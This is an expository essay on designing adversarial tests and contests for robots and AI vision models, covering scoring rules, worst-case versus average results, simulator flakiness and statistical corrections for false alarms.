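A score factor that gives partial credit for rescued runs can hide what an adversarial test is meant to find. Suppose an adversary sets 100 traps for a delivery robot. The robot escapes 60 by itself, an operator rescues it from 36, and it stays stuck in 4. If an escape earns one point and a rescue earns half a point, the robot scores 60 + 18 = 78. A second robot, with no operator, escapes 78 traps and stays stuck in 22. It also scores 78, although the first robot needs more staff and the second will leave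 far more parcels undelivered.

A time multiplier can be even more lenient. If an operator helps a robot that would otherwise stay stuck behind a bin, the robot gets a finishing time with a 20% penalty instead of failing to finish.

Separate classes avoid mixing the two kinds of robot but, like the multiplier, can treat brief help the same as constant steering. Prohibiting operator help gives the clearest evidence of what a robot can do alone, if the organisers can enforce the ban. However, many robots on public streets normally have remote operators, and a ban would leave that arrangement untested. An adversary might also attack the operator's connection. The survey by Li and colleagues lists sensor jamming among the threats to embodied AI, and jamming a radio link could disable a robot that depends on its operator.

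Testers would probably learn the most by testing the robot twice, once with remote control banned and once with its usual operator. In the second test, the adversary could attack the operator's connection to the robot if the threat model allows it. For each test, testers would publish the number of runs the robot completed alone, completed with help, and failed. This recommendation is an inference, since none of the four contests compared different ways of scoring the same runs under attack.

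The operator's skill also affects the second test. In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely controlled robots, members of the judging panel operated the robots after 45 to 60 minutes of training, according to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024). A team therefore couldn't win just by having an exceptional operator, but a delivery company's experienced staff would probably do better than the judges.

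### Contests that include an opponent

In most robot contests, teams do not try to break each other's robots. A half-marathon team that notices a rival's robot veering towards shiny barriers can't add more of those barriers to the course, so the weakness may never affect the result, even if several competitors know about it.

Some contests include an opponent. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes ten-minute games of capture the flag between teams of three robot boats on a lake at the US Military Academy at West Point. The opposing boats can create situations that no fixed course would contain. But each side in these games, as in Beijing's robot fights, is trying to win, and has little reason to look for other weaknesses once one line of attack works.

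Competitors in the UAV Testing Competition are the testers, so they have a direct reason to search for failures. Khatiri (2024) describes the first edition, in which teams wrote programs to generate difficult tests for the drone software PX4. The obstacles in a test can't overlap and must stay inside a 70 by 40 metre rectangle. Teams earn points for dangerous tests and for variety, so submitting 20 slight variations of the same test is a poor strategy.

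Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, tried their method on the contest's missions. They trained a small neural network on about 2,700 simulated flights to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. They used the network to check many layouts quickly, then ran the most promising ones in the full simulator. On average, 42% of these turned out to be dangerous, compared with about 10% of the random layouts used for training. More than half of the selected layouts were still false alarms, so the check in the full simulator was essential. Because every team attacks the same software, the contest ranks testers and does not compare drones.

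A contest at the computer vision conference CVPR also ranked attackers. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* that 54 teams altered camera images and questions to mislead AI models that interpret driving scenes. The contest did not involve moving vehicles. The teams knew which model they were attacking in the first phase, but in the second phase a hidden model accounted for half of the score.

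The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second. An attack tailored to one model may work badly on another, but the second phase also used new scenes, and the team that rose to second had changed its method. Organisers of a robot contest could similarly hold back one robot from the attackers to find out whether a weakness is specific to one design or common to several.

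*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest for programs that classify images. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images to cause mistakes, and defences, which had to classify the altered images correctly. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 previously unseen images. If an attack altered a pixel by more than the permitted amount, which was at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, the organisers' software reduced the change to the limit. In a physical test, a judge could enforce a similar limit by measuring how far the adversary had moved an object.

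Hackers have also begun to compete against robots. VicOne, a security company, ran a contest with simulated robots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2026.

### Published rules and tuning

A contest needs published rules so that teams know what they have to do, but teams can also use those rules to decide what to optimise. In the pendulum contest, one team tuned its controller directly to the contest's performance formula. It did well in simulation but had no successes in ten trials in one hardware track and two successes in the other. The tuning may not have caused the poor hardware results, because the team couldn't attend the conference to adjust its controller to the real pendulum.

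Attackers tune to the formula as well. In the CVPR contest, the score for each question was

(100 − C) × S × 0.99ˣ,

where C is the correctness of the model's answer out of 100, S is the similarity between the original and altered images, and x is the number of characters added to the question. Adding 50 characters reduces the score by about 39%, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. Several leading teams therefore left the questions unchanged and put most of their effort into the images. Their choice shows what the formula rewarded, and is poor evidence that someone attacking a real car would also prefer images.

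An adversarial tester can publish the threat model and scoring rules while keeping the test conditions secret until the run. Each condition can be a surprise only once, because a developer who has seen it can train the robot to handle it. Old conditions are still useful for checking that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest for attacking software agents that adds the attacks to open benchmarks. A similar collection of scenes for robots would be useful, but a robot that passes all of them might still fail in a scene that nobody has added.

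### When the average picks the wrong robot

Suppose robot A succeeds 95% of the time in nine conditions and 10% of the time in a tenth, when low sunlight shines into its camera. Robot B succeeds 80% of the time in all ten. A contest that weights the conditions equally would rank A first, with an average of 86.5% to B's 80%. An adversary who can pick the condition would choose low sunlight every time, and A would then succeed in 10% of runs and B in 80%.

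Either robot could be the better purchase. A has the higher overall success rate as long as low sunlight affects fewer than about 18% of runs, since 95 − 85 × 0.176 is 80. A warehouse that gets ten minutes of low sun a day should probably buy A, unless someone has a reason to make the robot fail deliberately, for example by shining a lamp into its camera.

The 2017 contest produced a reversal of this kind among image classifiers rather than robots. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. The defence in 24th place averaged 87.2%, with a worst case of 53.6%. Kurakin and colleagues calculated these worst-case scores after the contest, and the scores did not affect the ranking.

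With 5,000 images per attack, the margin of error on the 11.8% is only about one percentage point, so bad luck can't explain it. The 53.6% is fairly strong evidence of robustness because, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), this defence was based on a publicly released model, and some attackers had designed their attacks with full access to that model. Still, the figure is only the worst result among the submitted attacks, and a new attack could push it lower.

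### When the worst result is bad luck

A tester who looks only at the worst result can make the opposite mistake, because robot tests have far fewer than 5,000 runs per condition. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80% in all ten conditions, and each condition gets five runs. Each condition then has about a 26% chance of showing three or fewer successes, a rate of 60% or less. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.737¹⁰, or about 95%, even though the robot has no special weakness. There is also a 45% chance that at least one condition will show 40% or less.

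The tester can check whether the suspicious condition really lowers the success rate by running the robot in it again and leaving out the original five runs, which are biased because they are the reason for choosing it. If the tester treats 12 or fewer successes in 20 new runs as a sign of weakness, they would wrongly flag a condition with a true success rate of 80% only about 3% of the time, and would catch one with a true rate of 50% about 87% of the time.

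RedVLA shows why fresh runs matter. The model π0.5 behaved unsafely far less often when each scene was rerun once than in the original search, which allowed several attempts.

Many simulators also give different results when the same test runs twice. Software testers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures found in a search of the driving software Apollo were not completely reproducible. An automated search that runs each test only once may build its next tests on a chance failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns of this risk in searches that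 use a single simulator.

Flakiness also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. A tester might remove objects from a scene one at a time until the robot stops failing, then blame the last object removed. If the robot fails only half the time in the same scene, one successful run after removing a chair is weak evidence that the chair caused the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem, with a mobile robot as one of its two test systems.

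Checking several suspicious conditions brings back some of the risk of false alarms. With five conditions and 20 fresh runs in each, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 3% to about 15%. A common remedy is the Holm correction, which Zhang and colleagues use in LIBERO-MAX to compare many policies. It requires stronger evidence for the most extreme result and slightly weaker evidence for each one after it. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the worst of the five conditions would need 11 or fewer successes to be flagged, rather than 12 or fewer, so the test becomes only slightly stricter.

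### What a physical contest with attackers would cost

None of the physical contests in Perry, Nancy, Hong Kong or Beijing had teams submit both robots and traps and then tested every robot against every trap. Doing this on the scale of the 2017 contest would be impossible, because each defence there faced about 145 attacks on 5,000 images. This estimate comes from the winning defence's 691,044 correct answers, which were 95.3% of about 725,000.

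With ten robots, ten traps and five runs for each pair, a physical contest would need 500 runs. At 15 minutes per run, including resetting the scene, these would take 125 hours on a single course. Five runs per pair would still produce many false alarms.

Organisers could save time by starting with one or two runs per pair and using the remaining runs where the results are unclear. However, a tester who checks after every run and stops as soon as the robot looks bad will report too many failures. *AnyRank* (2026) proposes a way to rank robot policies that lets testers collect runs one at a time while keeping the error rate at a level they set in advance. It is designed to compare policies, so organisers would have to adapt it to find each robot's worst trap, then confirm the result with fresh runs.
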